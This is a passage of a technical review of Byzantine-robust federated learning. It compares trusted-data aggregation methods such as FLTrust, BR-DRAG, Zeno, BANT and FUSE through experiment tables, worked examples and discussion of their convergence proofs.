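The original experiments mostly used 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, with half of each class's images going to one group of ten clients. With 100 representative trusted examples, FLTrust reached 82% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without attackers and at least 80% under every attack. Plain averaging reached 84% without attackers. The coordinate-wise median reached 75% without attackers and 25% under an attack designed for it. One of the attacks was adaptive, meaning it optimised malicious updates against FLTrust's own formula. FLTrust withstood it with 40% to 60% of clients malicious, depending on the dataset, and withstood older attacks on MNIST with up to 90% malicious. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist.

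The CIFAR-10 results may be hard to reproduce. In *FoggyTrust*, Rassou and Gonzalez (2026) built on the official code but could not reach such high accuracy. They suspected that the original experiments used an undisclosed starting model or preprocessing step.

On MNIST, accuracy improved only slightly when Cao and colleagues increased the trusted dataset from 100 to 500 examples. Accuracy depended far more on the class mix, which they varied by raising one class's share of the trusted data from 10%, its natural share, to 100%. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

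| Share of one class | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, adaptive attack | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95 | 94 | 82 | 80 |
| 20% | 95 | 93 | 82 | 80 |
| 40% | 94 | 92 | 82 | 73 |
| 60% | 92 | 87 | 79 | 32 |
| 80% | 89 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 100% | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

At a share of 80%, the CIFAR-10 model did no better than random guessing, even though every client was honest and the clients together held plenty of images from all ten classes. At 60%, it lost only three points without attackers but 48 under the adaptive attack, so an operator who tested only with honest clients would probably miss this weakness.

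A simplified classifier shows which clients lose weight. Suppose it has ten classes, currently predicts each with probability 0.1, and trains only its output biases, one number per class. A dataset with class shares r_1, …, r_10 then produces an update proportional to (r_1 − 0.1, …, r_10 − 0.1). If the trusted data has class shares q_k, the client's cosine has the same sign as

Σ q_k r_k − 0.1.

A client with a single class therefore gets positive weight only if that class makes up more than a tenth of the trusted data. If the trusted data lacks three classes and covers the other seven equally, clients that hold only a missing class have a cosine of −0.51, and the other single-class clients have a cosine of 0.22. The difference between the two groups is less sharp in real networks, because they train many more parameters and their predictions change, but clients whose classes are missing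 from the trusted data are still the most likely to be excluded.

### Separate trusted data for each group

Rassou and Gonzalez note that FLTrust may give honest clients low trust scores because their data differs from the server's. Their method, FoggyTrust, divides clients into groups with similar data and gives each group an intermediate server with its own trusted dataset. Each group runs FLTrust internally, and the central server then combines the group updates, for example by plain averaging. Because the central server does not score the groups, a group with unusual data keeps its influence on the global model, but so would a group made up entirely of attackers.

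On CIFAR-10, with clients divided into ten groups by their most common class, FoggyTrust improved on FLTrust by over 50% under two attacks that optimise malicious updates against Krum and the trimmed mean. FoggyTrust also had ten times as much trusted data as FLTrust, because each group received 100 examples. When Rassou and Gonzalez divided 100 examples among the ten groups on MNIST, accuracy without attackers fell from 96.27% to 78.82%.

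Another experiment used photographs from wildlife cameras in a semi-desert, a savanna and a grassland, with ten clients in each region. Under the attack designed for the trimmed mean, FLTrust's accuracy fell from 63.83% to 42.97% and FoggyTrust's from 64.55% to 60.29%. Plain averaging did best in all three settings, including the two with attackers. This shows that trust scores can reduce accuracy more than they protect it when clients differ for natural reasons. It does not show that plain averaging is safe, because the runs lasted only 200 rounds and neither attack targeted it.

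### Correcting updates instead of dropping them

Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, object that zeroing negative cosines discards useful honest updates. Their method, BR-DRAG, keeps every client and turns its update towards the server's:

v_i = (1 − λ_i)(‖x_0‖/‖x_i‖) x_i + λ_i x_0, where λ_i = k(1 − cos_i).

The server then takes the plain average of the v_i. The constant k sets the strength of the correction, and the experiments used k = 0.5.

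In the two-dimensional example, A's update becomes (0.82, 0.54), B's becomes (0.5, 0.5) and the attacker's becomes (0.68, −0.64). Their average is (0.67, 0.13). B's original update now has a weight of 0.17 instead of zero. The attacker's original update and the server's own update, which enters through the λ_i terms, each have a weight of 0.27. The result is still far from the honest average of (0.4, 0.8) because the server's update pointed in a quite different direction from that average.

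BR-DRAG prevents the sideways attack that defeats FLTrust when all clients are malicious. With k = 0.5, the component of v_i along the server's update is (1 + cos_i²)/2 times the length of that update, so even a malicious update moves the model at least half as far in the server's direction as the server's own update would.

Xiao and colleagues prove convergence for smooth losses, including non-convex ones, with any proportion of malicious clients. With a suitably small step size, the average squared gradient shrinks at a rate of 1/√T over T rounds. The theorem assumes that the server's update is never shorter than some fixed positive fraction of any honest client's update. With exact gradients and representative trusted data, this assumption fails near the optimum when clients are non-IID. At θ = 2 in the one-parameter example, the clients' gradients are nonzero but cancel, so the server's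 gradient is zero. Xiao and colleagues checked the ratio of the update lengths during training on CIFAR-100 and found that it stayed within bounds, perhaps because noise kept the server's update from shrinking to zero. The convergence bound also has no term for a mismatch between trusted and client data, since the analysis treats the server's gradients as gradients of the overall objective.

The experiments used 40 clients, ten per round, and 3,000 trusted examples, 30 times as many as in most of the FLTrust tests. On CIFAR-10, with 30% of clients carrying out sign-flipping attacks, BR-DRAG scored 13.4 and 9.8 points higher than FLTrust at two levels of non-IID data. BR-DRAG also kept converging when 60% of clients were malicious.

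Xiao and colleagues then made the trusted data worse in three ways, and each lowered accuracy:

- They reduced its size, within a range of 6,000 to 2,000 examples.
- They replaced between 2.5% and 10% of the examples with corrupted ones. With 5% corrupted, BR-DRAG was about as accurate as FLTrust with clean data.
- They removed three classes. BR-DRAG still beat FLTrust with all classes present.

The third result is difficult to interpret because the dataset for these tests is CIFAR-100 in the paper's text but CIFAR-10 in the figure caption. The server therefore lacked either 3% or 30% of the classes.

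The comparison with FLTrust is also doubtful. The formula Xiao and colleagues give for it keeps the length of each client's update and replaces its direction with the server's, whereas the original rule keeps the client's direction and uses the server's length. In a separate test, they put trust scores into BR-DRAG with the correct direction and length, and BR-DRAG's own correction still did better. But the trust-score version divided by the number of clients instead of the sum of the scores, so low scores also shortened the step. In the two-dimensional example, it would move the model by 0.33 instead of 0.71.

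### A reference built from clients' data

*FedIDM* (Yang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) avoids the mismatch by building its reference from clients' data. Each client creates a few synthetic examples whose average features, computed by randomly initialised networks, match those of its real data. The server pools these examples, corrects labels that look false and trains the model on them. In a second stage, the server uses the pooled examples to compute a reference update. It blends each client's update with recent global updates and drops the blended updates that point away from the reference. It then groups clients with similar scores and keeps one from each group. Finally, it removes the updates that cause the highest loss on the synthetic data and averages the rest, weighted by score.

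In the tests, half of the participating clients were malicious in half of the 1,000 rounds. On CIFAR-10, FLTrust reached 63.1% accuracy under "A Little Is Enough", and 66.0% and 23.8% under two attacks that shift the honest mean in a harmful direction by an amount chosen to get past the defence. FedIDM reached about 86% under all three. On 20 classes from Tiny-ImageNet, FLTrust reached 51% to 53% and FedIDM 72% to 73%. Bulyan and Multi-Krum were close to random guessing on both datasets.

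Yang and colleagues attribute FLTrust's losses to a trusted dataset that differed from the clients' overall data. They do not describe that dataset, so readers cannot check the explanation or separate the dataset's effect from that of having so many attackers.

Attackers help create FedIDM's reference data, so it is not trusted data in FLTrust's sense. The tests let them falsify only the labels of their synthetic examples. On CIFAR-10, the server repaired 71% of the false labels under one attack and 84% under another, and FedIDM failed without this protection. An attacker could instead invent a whole dataset with consistent labels, and the server would again be unable to tell apart the two federations described earlier.

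### Training on the server's data

FLTrust does not include the server's update in the average. If FLTrust treated the server as one more client, the server's update would always get the highest possible score, because its cosine with itself is 1. In the two-dimensional example, it would take 42% of the weight. With 100 clients whose scores average 0.1, it would take 9%, as much as ten typical clients, even if the server held only 100 examples.

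Cao and colleagues tried this on MNIST. Accuracy fell from 95% to 93% without attackers and from 94% to 6% under the adaptive attack. They attribute the poorer results to the small size of the trusted dataset. That seems reasonable for the two-point loss, but it does not make clear why one more honest update should make accuracy collapse under attack.

Mai, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning*, reached the opposite conclusion about using server data for training. In their method the server filters the client updates, takes the geometric median of the rest and limits the length of the result. It then trains the new model for a few steps on its own data, with that loss multiplied by a constant γ. The aim is to minimise

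γF_0(θ) + F_H(θ),

where F_0 is the loss on the server's data and F_H the honest objective. The operator can thus choose how much the server's data counts. If the server's data has its minimum at 0 in the one-parameter example and γ = 0.1, the combined minimum is 2/1.1 = 1.82. FLTrust would end at 0.

The server's data in the experiments was deliberately poor. For EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten letters and digits, the server had 900 computer-drawn characters in a cursive font. For CIFAR-10, it had 900 photographs from another collection, STL-10, which lacks CIFAR-10's frog class. Models trained on the server's data alone reached at most about 22% accuracy. Half of the malicious clients flipped the signs of their updates, and the other half trained on false labels.

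Mai and colleagues tested two filters. The angle filter drops updates with negative cosines, as FLTrust does, but does not score the rest. The loss filter drops the half of the updates that seem least likely to reduce the server's loss. The table shows accuracy on strongly non-IID CIFAR-10 data, with γ = 0.1 where the server trained.

| Malicious clients | Server trains | No filter | Angle filter | Loss filter |
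|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | 71.40 | 61.87 | 67.38 |
| None | yes | 71.06 | 68.70 | 67.77 |
| 30% | no | 61.36 | 43.63 | 52.03 |
| 30% | yes | 61.53 | 61.81 | 64.72 |
| 60% | no | 11.78 | 11.07 | 11.81 |
| 60% | yes | 12.61 | 16.09 | 44.60 |

The first row shows how excluding updates affects accuracy when the server's data comes from elsewhere. Compared with no filter, the angle filter lowered accuracy by 9.5 points with no attackers and by almost 18 points with 30% malicious clients. Mai and colleagues attribute this to the loss of honest updates, because the geometric median can handle a minority of attackers without the filter.

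Training on the server's data recovered most of these losses, but did little alone against a malicious majority. The server sampled 20 clients per round, so with 60% of clients malicious, attackers outnumbered honest clients in about three quarters of rounds. Only the loss filter and server training together reached a useful accuracy. On strongly non-IID EMNIST data with 60% of clients malicious, the combination reached 77.32%, compared with 2.22% for the loss filter alone. Unlike in FLTrust, training on the server's data here adds an honest participant to every round, even when few of the sampled clients are honest.

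Giving that participant too much weight caused new problems. Without attackers or filters, CIFAR-10 accuracy fell from 71.60% at γ = 0.05 to 67.68% at γ = 2. The angle filter could also halt training. On moderately non-IID EMNIST data without attackers, accuracy with this filter was 85.03% at γ = 0.1 but 68.39% at γ = 0.5, and it fell to 35.05% with 30% malicious clients. Mai and colleagues found that the model had settled near a minimum of the server's loss, where the filter rejected every sampled client's update; the loss filter avoided this because it always keeps half of the updates. They leave theoretical guarantees to future work and did not test attacks designed to exploit the server's data.

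## Weights from a test loss on server data: BANT

A server with trusted data can also test an update directly, by applying it to the model and checking whether the loss on that data falls. *Zeno* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2018) used this test to decide which updates to average. BANT (Byzantines ANTidote) bases each update's aggregation weight on how much the loss falls. Both methods are meant to work even if only one client is honest, but they rely on server data that resembles the honest clients' data.

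### Zeno's score and the flaw in its proof

In each round, Zeno's server waits for all the gradients and then draws a few fresh examples from its own data. If F_r is the average loss on those examples, the score of client i's gradient g_i is

F_r(θ) − F_r(θ − ηg_i) − ρ‖g_i‖²

The first two terms measure how much the client's step would lower the loss. The last term penalises long updates, which do more harm if they are malicious. The server drops the b updates with the lowest scores and takes the plain average of the rest, where b must be at least f.

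Suppose 15 of 20 clients are malicious and b = 15, so the server keeps five updates. Since there are five honest clients, each malicious update it keeps replaces an honest one with a lower score. The server therefore keeps a malicious update only if it looks at least as useful as an honest one.

Xie and colleagues state that the average squared gradient falls at a rate of 1/√T towards an error floor, even for non-convex losses. For non-IID clients, the floor includes a term of order b/n, and the result requires a server that can sample from the entire training dataset. They give the example of volunteer computing, where a coordinator holds all the data and hands out parts of it, but a federated server has no such access.

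The bound does not depend on how many examples the server uses for scoring, so Xie and colleagues concluded that one example is enough in theory. In *Trial and Trust*, Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues (2025) found an error in the proof, which treats F_r at the new model as an unbiased estimate of the true loss there. This would be correct if the model had been fixed before the server drew the examples, but the server used those examples to help choose the model.

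A server that tests updates on a single example can choose a malicious one. Let each example z be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the loss be ½(θ − z)². The expected loss is lowest at θ = 0, where it equals 0.5. One honest client sends a gradient close to zero, and two malicious clients send updates that would move the model to +1 and −1. The server draws one example and keeps the update with the lowest loss on it. If the example is +1, the server keeps the update that moves the model to +1, because it cuts the loss on that example from 0.5 to 0, even though the expected loss at θ = 1 is 1. If the example is −1, the server keeps the update that moves the model to −1, where the expected loss is also 1.

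With a small ρ, the attackers can repeat this in every round, and the squared gradient stays at 1. Under Zeno's bound, it should be near zero when the honest client uses a large batch and training is long, so both the stated result and its proof fail. More scoring examples reduce the damage. If 100 examples have a mean of 0.1, an update from θ = 0 can score better than a zero gradient only by moving the model to a point between 0 and 0.2, which raises the expected loss by at most 0.02.

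### How BANT sets the weights

BANT's server keeps one fixed trial dataset of N examples. Let F_0 be the average loss on it. After the clients send their gradients, the server takes four steps.

1. It scores each client by the fall in the trial loss, s_i = F_0(θ) − F_0(θ − ηg_i).
2. It sets negative scores to zero and divides by their sum to get shares r_i. If no score is positive, every share is 1/n.
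3. It updates a running average of the weights, w_i = (1 − β)w_i,old + βr_i.
4. It moves the model to θ − η Σ w_i g_i, summing only over clients with a positive score.

The running average protects honest clients whose small batches happen to produce a bad gradient. Without it, one such round would reduce their weight to zero. But an attacker could also build up weight by behaving well for a while and then attack. Step 4 prevents this because stored weight has no effect in a round where the client's update would raise the trial loss.

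This example uses the three honest clients with minima at 0, 0 and 6, and adds a malicious client that always sends −4. The trial data is representative, so F_0(θ) = ½(θ − 2)². The model is at θ = 4, where the trial loss is 2. The step size is 0.1, β is ½ and each old weight is ¼.

| Client | Gradient | Trial loss after its step | Score | New weight | Weight used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, minimum at 0 | 4 | 1.28 | 0.72 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
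| Honest, minimum at 0 | 4 | 1.28 | 0.72 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Honest, minimum at 6 | −2 | 2.42 | −0.42 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Malicious | −4 | 2.88 | −0.88 | 0.125 | 0 |

The model moves to 3.7. The server ignores both the malicious client and the honest client at 6 because they pull the model away from 2. It ignores them again in the following rounds, and the weight of the client at 6 halves each time. After seven rounds the model stops at 2.02, close to the honest optimum. The client at 6 never moved the model, and the result reflects its objective only because the trial data did. If the trial loss had its minimum at 0 instead, training would end at 0, as if the server had dropped this client from the start.

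An honest update can also fail the test because it is too long. Near the minimum of the trial loss, non-IID clients still send gradients of ordinary size, so each client's step alone would overshoot the minimum. In the example, the server ignores all three honest clients whenever θ is between 1.79 and 2.11. A step size of 0.01 narrows this range to 1.98–2.01.

### The first theorem, term by term

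BANT's first theorem assumes that the trial loss is convex and smooth with constant L, and that the clients' gradient noise has variance at most σ². Let F be the average loss over all clients' data. For every honest client,

‖∇F_i(θ) − ∇F(θ)‖² ≤ δ₁ + δ₂‖∇F(θ)‖², with δ₂ ≤ 1/12.

If the step size is at most 1/(13L), the average of E‖∇F‖² over T rounds is at most

(4/β) · (n/(n − f)) · (F_0(θ_0) − F_0,min)/(ηT) + 6Lησ² + 3δ₁ + 4ζ(N)

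The first term shrinks with more rounds. Its factor n/(n − f), the ratio of all clients to honest ones, comes from how BANT sets the shares. By convexity, the combined step does at least as well as the share-weighted average of the separate steps. Because the shares are proportional to the positive scores, the share-weighted average score is at least the plain average over all n clients, with negative scores counted as zero. Malicious clients can only add to the sum in that plain average, so progress is at least 1/n times the sum of the honest scores. With one honest client among 20, the guarantee still holds but requires about 20 times as many rounds as with no attackers.

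The term 6Lησ² is the effect of gradient noise, and a smaller step size reduces it.

The heterogeneity term, 3δ₁, does not shrink with longer training or smaller steps. It arises largely because the trial data may come from a distribution as unusual as any honest client's. In the three-client example without attackers, δ₁ is 16, the squared distance between the gradient of the client at 6 and the average gradient. If the server's data resembled that client's, BANT would settle at θ = 6, where the squared gradient is also 16. An error of order δ₁ is therefore possible even when every client is honest.

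The last term, ζ(N), accounts for the difference between the trial examples and the distribution they came from. It shrinks as 1/N, up to logarithmic factors. Unlike Zeno's proof, this bound covers every model the updates might lead to, but it contains a factor that grows with the number of parameters. For a network with millions of parameters and a few hundred trial examples, the bound is too large to be informative.

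Molodtsov and colleagues criticise Zeno for requiring a representative sample of all clients' data, because collecting one undermines the privacy that federated learning is supposed to protect. BANT accepts a less representative sample, but this makes δ₁ larger.

A later analysis separates the server's mismatch from disagreement among honest clients. Shestakov, Aletov and Beznosikov (2026), in *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization*, study Grad-BANT, which estimates the fall in trial loss from the server's gradient:

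⟨∇F_0(θ), g_i⟩ − (Lη/2)‖g_i‖²

Their main subject is compressing the gradients, but the theorem also covers uncompressed ones. Suppose the squared distance between the server's gradient and the honest gradient is at most A + a‖∇F_H‖², with a < 1, and let δ₁ and δ₂ now describe the average spread of the honest gradients. For exact client gradients and a small enough step size, the part of the bound that remains after long training is

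2A/(1 − a) + 2Lηδ₁/(1 − a)

Only the server's mismatch, A, leaves an error that smaller steps cannot remove. The error from disagreement among honest clients shrinks with the step size, as did the range above in which the server ignored every client. This theorem also holds without convexity or the limit on δ₂.

Molodtsov and colleagues offer a second method, AutoBANT, for non-convex losses. Its server searches for the weights that minimise the trial loss after the combined step, F_0(θ − η Σ w_i g_i). The guarantee no longer contains the factor n/(n − f), and its noise term is divided by the number of honest clients, but it includes an additional error because the server solves the minimisation only approximately.

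### Twenty clients with and without trusted data

Without trusted data, the error floor depends on the number of attackers. The next table compares BANT's terms with the floor that Allouah and colleagues' theorem gives for the trimmed mean with B = 0 and exact gradients.

| Malicious clients of 20 | Trimmed mean, error floor | BANT, heterogeneity term | BANT, factor n/(n − f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35G² | 3δ₁ | 1.05 |
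| 8 | 36G² | 3δ₁ | 1.67 |
| 10 | no bound | 3δ₁ | 2.00 |

The bounds can be compared only in how they depend on f, because G² limits the average spread of honest gradients, δ₁ limits the distance of each one, and the theorems have different constants and assumptions. These are also upper bounds, so actual errors may be much smaller.

The trimmed mean's floor grows with f and is unbounded once half the clients are malicious. BANT's heterogeneity term does not depend on f, so attackers only slow training down. However, the term remains even when f is 1 or 0, and at f = 0 the trimmed mean has no floor. A server that expects few attackers may therefore gain nothing from BANT unless its trial data closely matches the clients' data.

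The impossibility proof for a server without its own data does not apply here. In the proof's ten-client example, the honest mean is 0 or 1, depending on whether the two clients at 4 are malicious. A representative sample of 100 trusted values usually has a mean within about 0.2 of 1 if those two clients are honest, and contains only 0s if they are malicious. The server can therefore tell the two cases apart, provided its sample is representative.

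### Semi-verified learning

Theory for combining a small clean sample with a large untrusted one predates BANT. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) introduced the semi-verified model. In this model, a fraction α of a large dataset comes from the distribution of interest, the rest may be anything, and the learner also has k verified examples from that distribution.

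When α is one half, the fake data can be a shifted copy of the real data, and no method can tell which half is real. A method can still return a short list of answers, one of which is guaranteed to be close to the right answer. Charikar and colleagues point out that about log m verified examples should be enough to choose among m candidates. A small trusted dataset can be so useful because choosing between a few explanations of the untrusted data takes far fewer examples than learning the answer from scratch.

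*High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers* (Zhao and Wan, 2023) applies this idea to distributed training by treating each client's gradient as one untrusted example. The server finds the directions in which the gradients vary most and removes clients whose gradients lie far out in those directions. It repeats this until only a few directions still have a large variance. In those directions the server uses its own gradient, and in all others it uses the average of the remaining clients' gradients, so a client can have an ordinary weight in one direction and none in another.

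If σ² bounds the variance of honest gradients in every direction, the error of the combined gradient is of order σ/√α when attackers take over clients at random, and of order σ/α when they can choose which clients to corrupt after seeing all the gradients. Zhao and Wan proved that no method can improve on these orders when the trusted dataset is small.

The attackers must not know the trusted data. Otherwise they could reflect half of the honest gradients through the server's own gradient, and the server could not tell which of the two mirror-image groups was honest. The theory also assumes IID data. With non-IID clients, differences among honest clients would also produce large variance, and the method might remove the clients that cause it.

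In a test on MNIST with 500 clients, 350 of them malicious, and 50 clean images, this method was more accurate than both a version of Zeno and a filter based on distance from the server's gradient. The network had about 25,000 parameters, but the theory requires the number of clients to grow in proportion to the number of parameters. Zhao and Wan acknowledge that their bound is weak when there are far fewer clients.

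Their lower bound applies to general distributions with limited variance, and stronger assumptions allow smaller errors. For Gaussian data with known covariance, Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, showed that the error ε can be as small as desired. The number of trusted examples required grows as log²(1/α)/ε⁴ and does not depend on the dimension. The number of untrusted examples grows so fast as ε shrinks that the result has little relevance to federations of ordinary size.

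### Distance from the trusted data against sample size

All the methods so far judge clients during training. Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, set the weights once, before training begins. For each source i they estimate a discrepancy d_i, the largest difference that any model in the chosen class could show between its loss on the source's data and its loss on the trusted data. If source i has m_i examples, the weights minimise

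Σ w_i d_i + λ √(Σ w_i²/m_i)

The first term shifts weight toward sources that resemble the trusted data. The second is a sampling error, which is smallest when weights are proportional to dataset size. As λ grows, the weights approach ordinary weighting by dataset size, and as λ goes to zero, all the weight shifts to the source closest to the trusted data.

Between these extremes, setting the derivatives to zero gives a simple rule. There is a cut-off ν such that

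w_i is proportional to m_i(ν − d_i) if d_i < ν, and w_i = 0 otherwise.

Suppose the sources are the trusted dataset, with 100 examples and d = 0, and a single client with 10,000 examples. With λ = 1 and a discrepancy of 0.05, the client gets 93% of the weight, compared with 99% when sources are weighted by size. If its discrepancy is 0.1 or more, it gets no weight, however many examples it has. An honest client with unusual data therefore loses weight gradually as its discrepancy grows, until it is excluded.

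The method relies on a bound on the trained model's loss on the target distribution. This bound requires no honest majority, but it covers corrupted datasets, not corrupted updates. A malicious client could present clean data while the server measures discrepancies, then send arbitrary updates during training. BANT tests every update, so it would detect these updates if they raised the trial loss.

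### BANT's experiments

Molodtsov and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an 11-million-parameter network, on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, IID data and 500 trial images. The table gives accuracy in per cent. All methods used the adaptive optimiser Adam, except where a defence required otherwise.

| Attack and share of malicious clients | Plain averaging | Clipping with mixing | Zeno | BANT | AutoBANT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
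| None | 90.2 | 91.5 | 91.0 | 86.4 | 90.6 |
| Label flipping, 50% | 20.7 | 88.7 | 15.6 | 86.1 | 88.4 |
| Sign flipping, 60% | 10.0 | 9.8 | 41.0 | 84.6 | 78.3 |
| Inner-product manipulation, 50% | 83.2 | 92.3 | 10.0 | 75.1 | 84.7 |
| Inner-product manipulation, 70% | 10.0 | 10.1 | 10.0 | 72.5 | 66.6 |
| A Little Is Enough, 40% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 85.6 | 88.2 |

BANT was the only method besides AutoBANT to stay well above random guessing in every row. However, it scored almost four points below plain averaging without attackers, and also did worse than plain averaging under inner-product manipulation by half the clients. In that attack, each malicious client sent −0.5 times the honest mean. With half the clients malicious, the average is therefore 0.25 times the honest mean and keeps its direction. With 70% malicious, the average is −0.05 times the honest mean, so its direction reverses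 and averaging fails.

Zeno's scores partly reflect its settings. The server dropped only three of the ten updates, fewer than the number of attackers in every attacked row, although Zeno requires the number of dropped updates (b) to be at least the number of attackers (f). In a second experiment, five hospitals trained a network to detect heart abnormalities in electrocardiograms, and the server had 100 recordings from a public dataset collected elsewhere. Zeno failed under every attack when it dropped two updates, but detected atrial fibrillation about as well as BANT when it dropped three.

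The hospital experiment is encouraging because the trial data came from outside the federation. For atrial fibrillation, the geometric mean of BANT's sensitivity and specificity was 0.95 without attackers and between 0.94 and 0.96 under attack. Results varied more for first-degree AV block, a rarer abnormality, and BANT detected only 67% of cases when 60% of hospitals flipped signs. The scores cover the whole federation, so they do not show whether the model performed worse for some hospitals than for others.

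On non-IID CIFAR-10 data, BANT's accuracy swung widely from round to round at the stronger of two levels of class imbalance, while AutoBANT improved more smoothly. However, AutoBANT was sensitive to how many steps the server took to search for the best weights. Under the "A Little Is Enough" attack, its accuracy rose from 56.5% with 15 search steps to 83.3% with 60, then fell to 71.5% with 75. The researchers attribute the fall to the search putting too much weight on a single client. AutoBANT also failed to converge with 100 trial images, whereas BANT remained stable.

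### How much trusted data is enough

Shestakov and colleagues tested the effect of the trusted dataset's size more closely. They ran Grad-BANT on IID CIFAR-10 data for 100 rounds. Six of the ten clients flipped labels, and gradients were compressed to half their size. They also trained the same network on the trusted images alone. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Trusted images | Grad-BANT, best round | Grad-BANT, last round | Trusted images alone, best |
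|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 84.4 | 68.3 | 28.7 |
| 500 | 84.1 | 67.4 | 43.9 |
| 1,000 | 83.9 | 62.2 | 54.2 |
| 1,500 | 84.0 | 83.5 | 60.9 |
| 2,000 | 83.8 | 83.8 | 65.3 |

Even with most clients malicious, federated training did much better than the server could by itself. With 1,500 images, the trusted images alone gave 60.9%. The paper's text reports 91.3% for the federated run, but the table it cites gives 84.0%, so the gain is either 30 or 23 points.

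The number of trusted images hardly affected the best accuracy, but it did affect the final accuracy. With 1,000 images or fewer, the model lost between 16 and 22 points of accuracy after its best round. A server would need reliable test data to know when to stop training, and a server with only 100 trusted images can set few aside for testing.

The content of the server's images mattered more than their number. The best accuracy was 83.1% with 1,500 greyscale images and 76.1% with heavily distorted ones. When the images covered only five of the ten classes, accuracy peaked at 82.8% but ended at 63.6%. With two classes it never exceeded 16.0%, although the four honest clients held all ten. Missing classes therefore harm this kind of test, as they harm cosine scoring.

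In these size tests every client had the same mix of classes, so a trusted dataset that suited one honest client suited them all. Shestakov and colleagues separately tested an uneven division of classes among clients. The strongest imbalance lowered accuracy from 91.0% to 84.2% without attackers, from 86.2% to 74.2% when 60% of clients flipped labels, and from 82.7% to 66.9% when 70% used inner-product manipulation. The drop was about twice as large with attackers, probably because fewer honest clients remained to supply the scarce classes and the server ignored some of their updates.

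## Weights that favour clients with high loss: FUSE

FedLAW lowers a client's weight when its loss is high. Fair federated learning raises it, because a high loss may mean that the shared model serves that client badly. In one common version, q-fair federated learning, the server minimises

(1/n) Σ F_i(θ)^(q+1) / (q + 1),

whose gradient is the average of F_i^q ∇F_i. Each client therefore multiplies its update by its own loss to the power q before sending it. With q = 0 all clients count equally, and a larger q gives more influence to clients with high loss.

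In the example with honest clients at 0, 0 and 6, setting q = 1 moves the optimum from 2 to 2.65. The loss of the client at 6 falls from 8 to 5.6, and the loss of each of the other two rises from 2 to 3.5. As q grows, the optimum approaches 3, where all three losses are 4.5.

This weighting makes honest clients with high loss look like attackers. At θ = 2 the three gradients are 2, 2 and −4, and multiplying them by the losses gives 4, 4 and −32. The client at 6 now sends an update eight times as long as the others'. If the server drops the longest update in every round to guard against attackers, the model ends at 0 and the client at 6, which the weighting was meant to help, has no influence.

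Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *H-nobs*, combined fairness weights with this kind of filter. Their server drops a share β of the updates, the longest ones, and averages the rest. They acknowledge that the filter inevitably removes some of the updates that promote fairness. Their convergence theorem for smooth losses covers a malicious share α below one third. With the best choice of its free constant, the error floor is

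σ² / (1 − C)², where C = 2α/(1 − β),

and σ is the largest distance between any client's weighted gradient and their mean. With α = β = 0.2 the floor is 4σ². Without attackers it is still σ², as large as the error from following the most unusual client alone.

### Rare data and wrong labels

A client can have a high loss because its data is rare or because its labels are wrong, so the loss alone does not show which clients deserve more weight. *FedPCA* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared clients with common data, rare data and wrong labels. Rare data has a high loss because the model has seen too little of it, and wrong labels have a high loss because networks tend to learn the correct pattern first. The two kinds of client can have the same range of losses, and which has the higher loss depends on how rare the data is and how many labels are wrong.

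Wu and colleagues tracked client weights on RSNA ICH, a dataset of head scans. A fair method gave more weight to clients with rare data, but also to clients with wrong labels. Adding a robust method reduced the weight of both groups. When some clients had wrong labels, existing fair methods did worse than plain federated averaging.

FedPCA adds a score, computed without labels, of how clearly the model separates a client's examples into groups. Rare data should give a high loss and poor separation, while a loss that is too high for the degree of separation suggests wrong labels. However, as with FedLAW's losses, a malicious client could report false values.

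Other work has found the same conflict between robustness and fairness. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi, 2025) cites a 2023 paper by Touat and Bouchenak on the misclassification of under-represented clients as adversaries. *Can Private Machine Learning Be Fair* (2025) reports that three robust training methods can introduce unfairness. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (Salazar, Araujo and colleagues, 2024) points out that one client may hold data from several groups. Protecting high-loss clients therefore does not necessarily protect minority groups.

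### Honest updates as mixtures of classes

*BOBA* (Bao and He, 2022) recognises unusual honest clients without fairness weights. It assumes that clients differ only in how much of each class they hold, so cat photographs come from the same distribution at every client. If a share p_ic of client i's data belongs to class c, and g_c is the expected gradient for that class, then the client's expected gradient is Σ_c p_ic g_c. The shares are non-negative and sum to 1, so a client with only one class has an extreme but valid mixture.

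BOBA's server first fits a low-dimensional space to the n − f updates closest to it, and projects all updates onto that space. It then uses a few labelled examples per class to estimate the share of each class in each client's data, drops clients with strongly negative estimates and averages the rest. For strongly convex losses, an error of at most Δ in the combined gradient leaves the model within 2Δ/μ of the optimum, where μ is the smallest curvature of the loss. Apart from sampling noise, Δ is proportional to the fraction of malicious clients, so it vanishes when every client is honest. The proof requires that any n − 2f honest clients still cover all the classes, which limits f when some classes are rare.

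On MNIST without attackers, Krum lowered the model's recall on one digit (the share of that digit's images that the model recognised) by 93.9 points compared with averaging. The coordinate-wise median lowered it by up to 75.4 points and BOBA by up to 4.5. On CIFAR-10, BOBA scored 68.2% under the worst of three attacks, and Multi-Krum, the next best, scored 54.8%.

Fairness weights break BOBA's rule that the shares sum to 1. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) noted in *FUSE* that multiplying an update by F_i^q also multiplies its shares by F_i^q, so they sum to F_i^q but remain non-negative. Their method keeps the non-negativity requirement and uses the sum as a separate test. The server takes five steps in each round.

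1. From 20 trusted examples per class, it computes a loss and a reference update g_c for each class.
2. For each client it finds the non-negative amounts a_ic that bring Σ a_ic g_c closest to the client's update.
3. It rejects clients whose amounts add up to more than 2.5 times the median total, up to f clients.
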